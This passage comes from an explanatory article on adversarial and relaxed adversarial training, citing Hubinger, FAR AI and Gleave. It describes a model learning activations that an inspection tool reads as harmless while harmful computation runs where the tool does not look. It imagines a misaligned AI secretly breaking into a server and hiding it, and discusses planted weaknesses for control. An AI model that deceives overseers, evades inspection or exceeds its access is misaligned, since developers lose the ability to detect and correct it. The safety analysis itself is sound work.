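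For instance, if the model would misbehave on half of such inputs, and one input in a million fits the description, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.000001, or one in two million. The first factor is harder to estimate, because the overseer has to predict how the model would respond to inputs it has never seen. Hubinger expects this to require tools that reveal how the model reaches its decisions.

Adversarial training on a model's internal activations is a crude version of the same idea. Some of the changes it makes to the activations may be ones that no input could produce, in which case the developers are training away behaviour that would never have occurred.

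Relaxed adversarial training also depends on helpers, so it has the same problem as graders. If developers train a model until an inspection tool detects nothing wrong, the model may learn activations that the tool classifies as harmless, while the computation behind its harmful behavior happens somewhere the tool does not check. FAR AI's agenda cites a precedent from image classifiers. Training them against small changes to images made them resist the standard attacks, but attacks built on a different network still worked, because the training had partly hidden the weakness from the standard attacks.

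### Weaknesses that people could use

If strong AI systems remain easy to fool, people might be able to exploit that. A commenter on FAR AI's agenda imagined a misaligned AI that has secretly broken into a server and has to hide this while answering questions from people trying to jailbreak it. The commenter also suggested making systems robust in general but leaving a few secret weaknesses. Gleave agreed that weaknesses in the main system could be useful in this way, and added that developers might be able to plant ones that are mathematically hard to find without knowing how they were made.

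However, Gleave expected the opportunity to be brief. An AI capable enough to be dangerous might soon become capable enough to repair itself, so its weaknesses would serve mainly as an early warning. Criminals and other AI systems could also use these weaknesses, and the commenter thought solving the robustness problem would do more good than harm.

The attack on KataGo required long practice against a copy of the program that never changed. People could not count on doing this to an AI that had escaped their control, because they might have no copy of it, and it could retrain itself in the meantime. Before release, developers can practice this way because they have the weights and can return the model to the same state after every failed attempt. If a jailbroken model confesses to breaking into a server, it may have invented the confession, but the developers can check whether the break-in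 happened.
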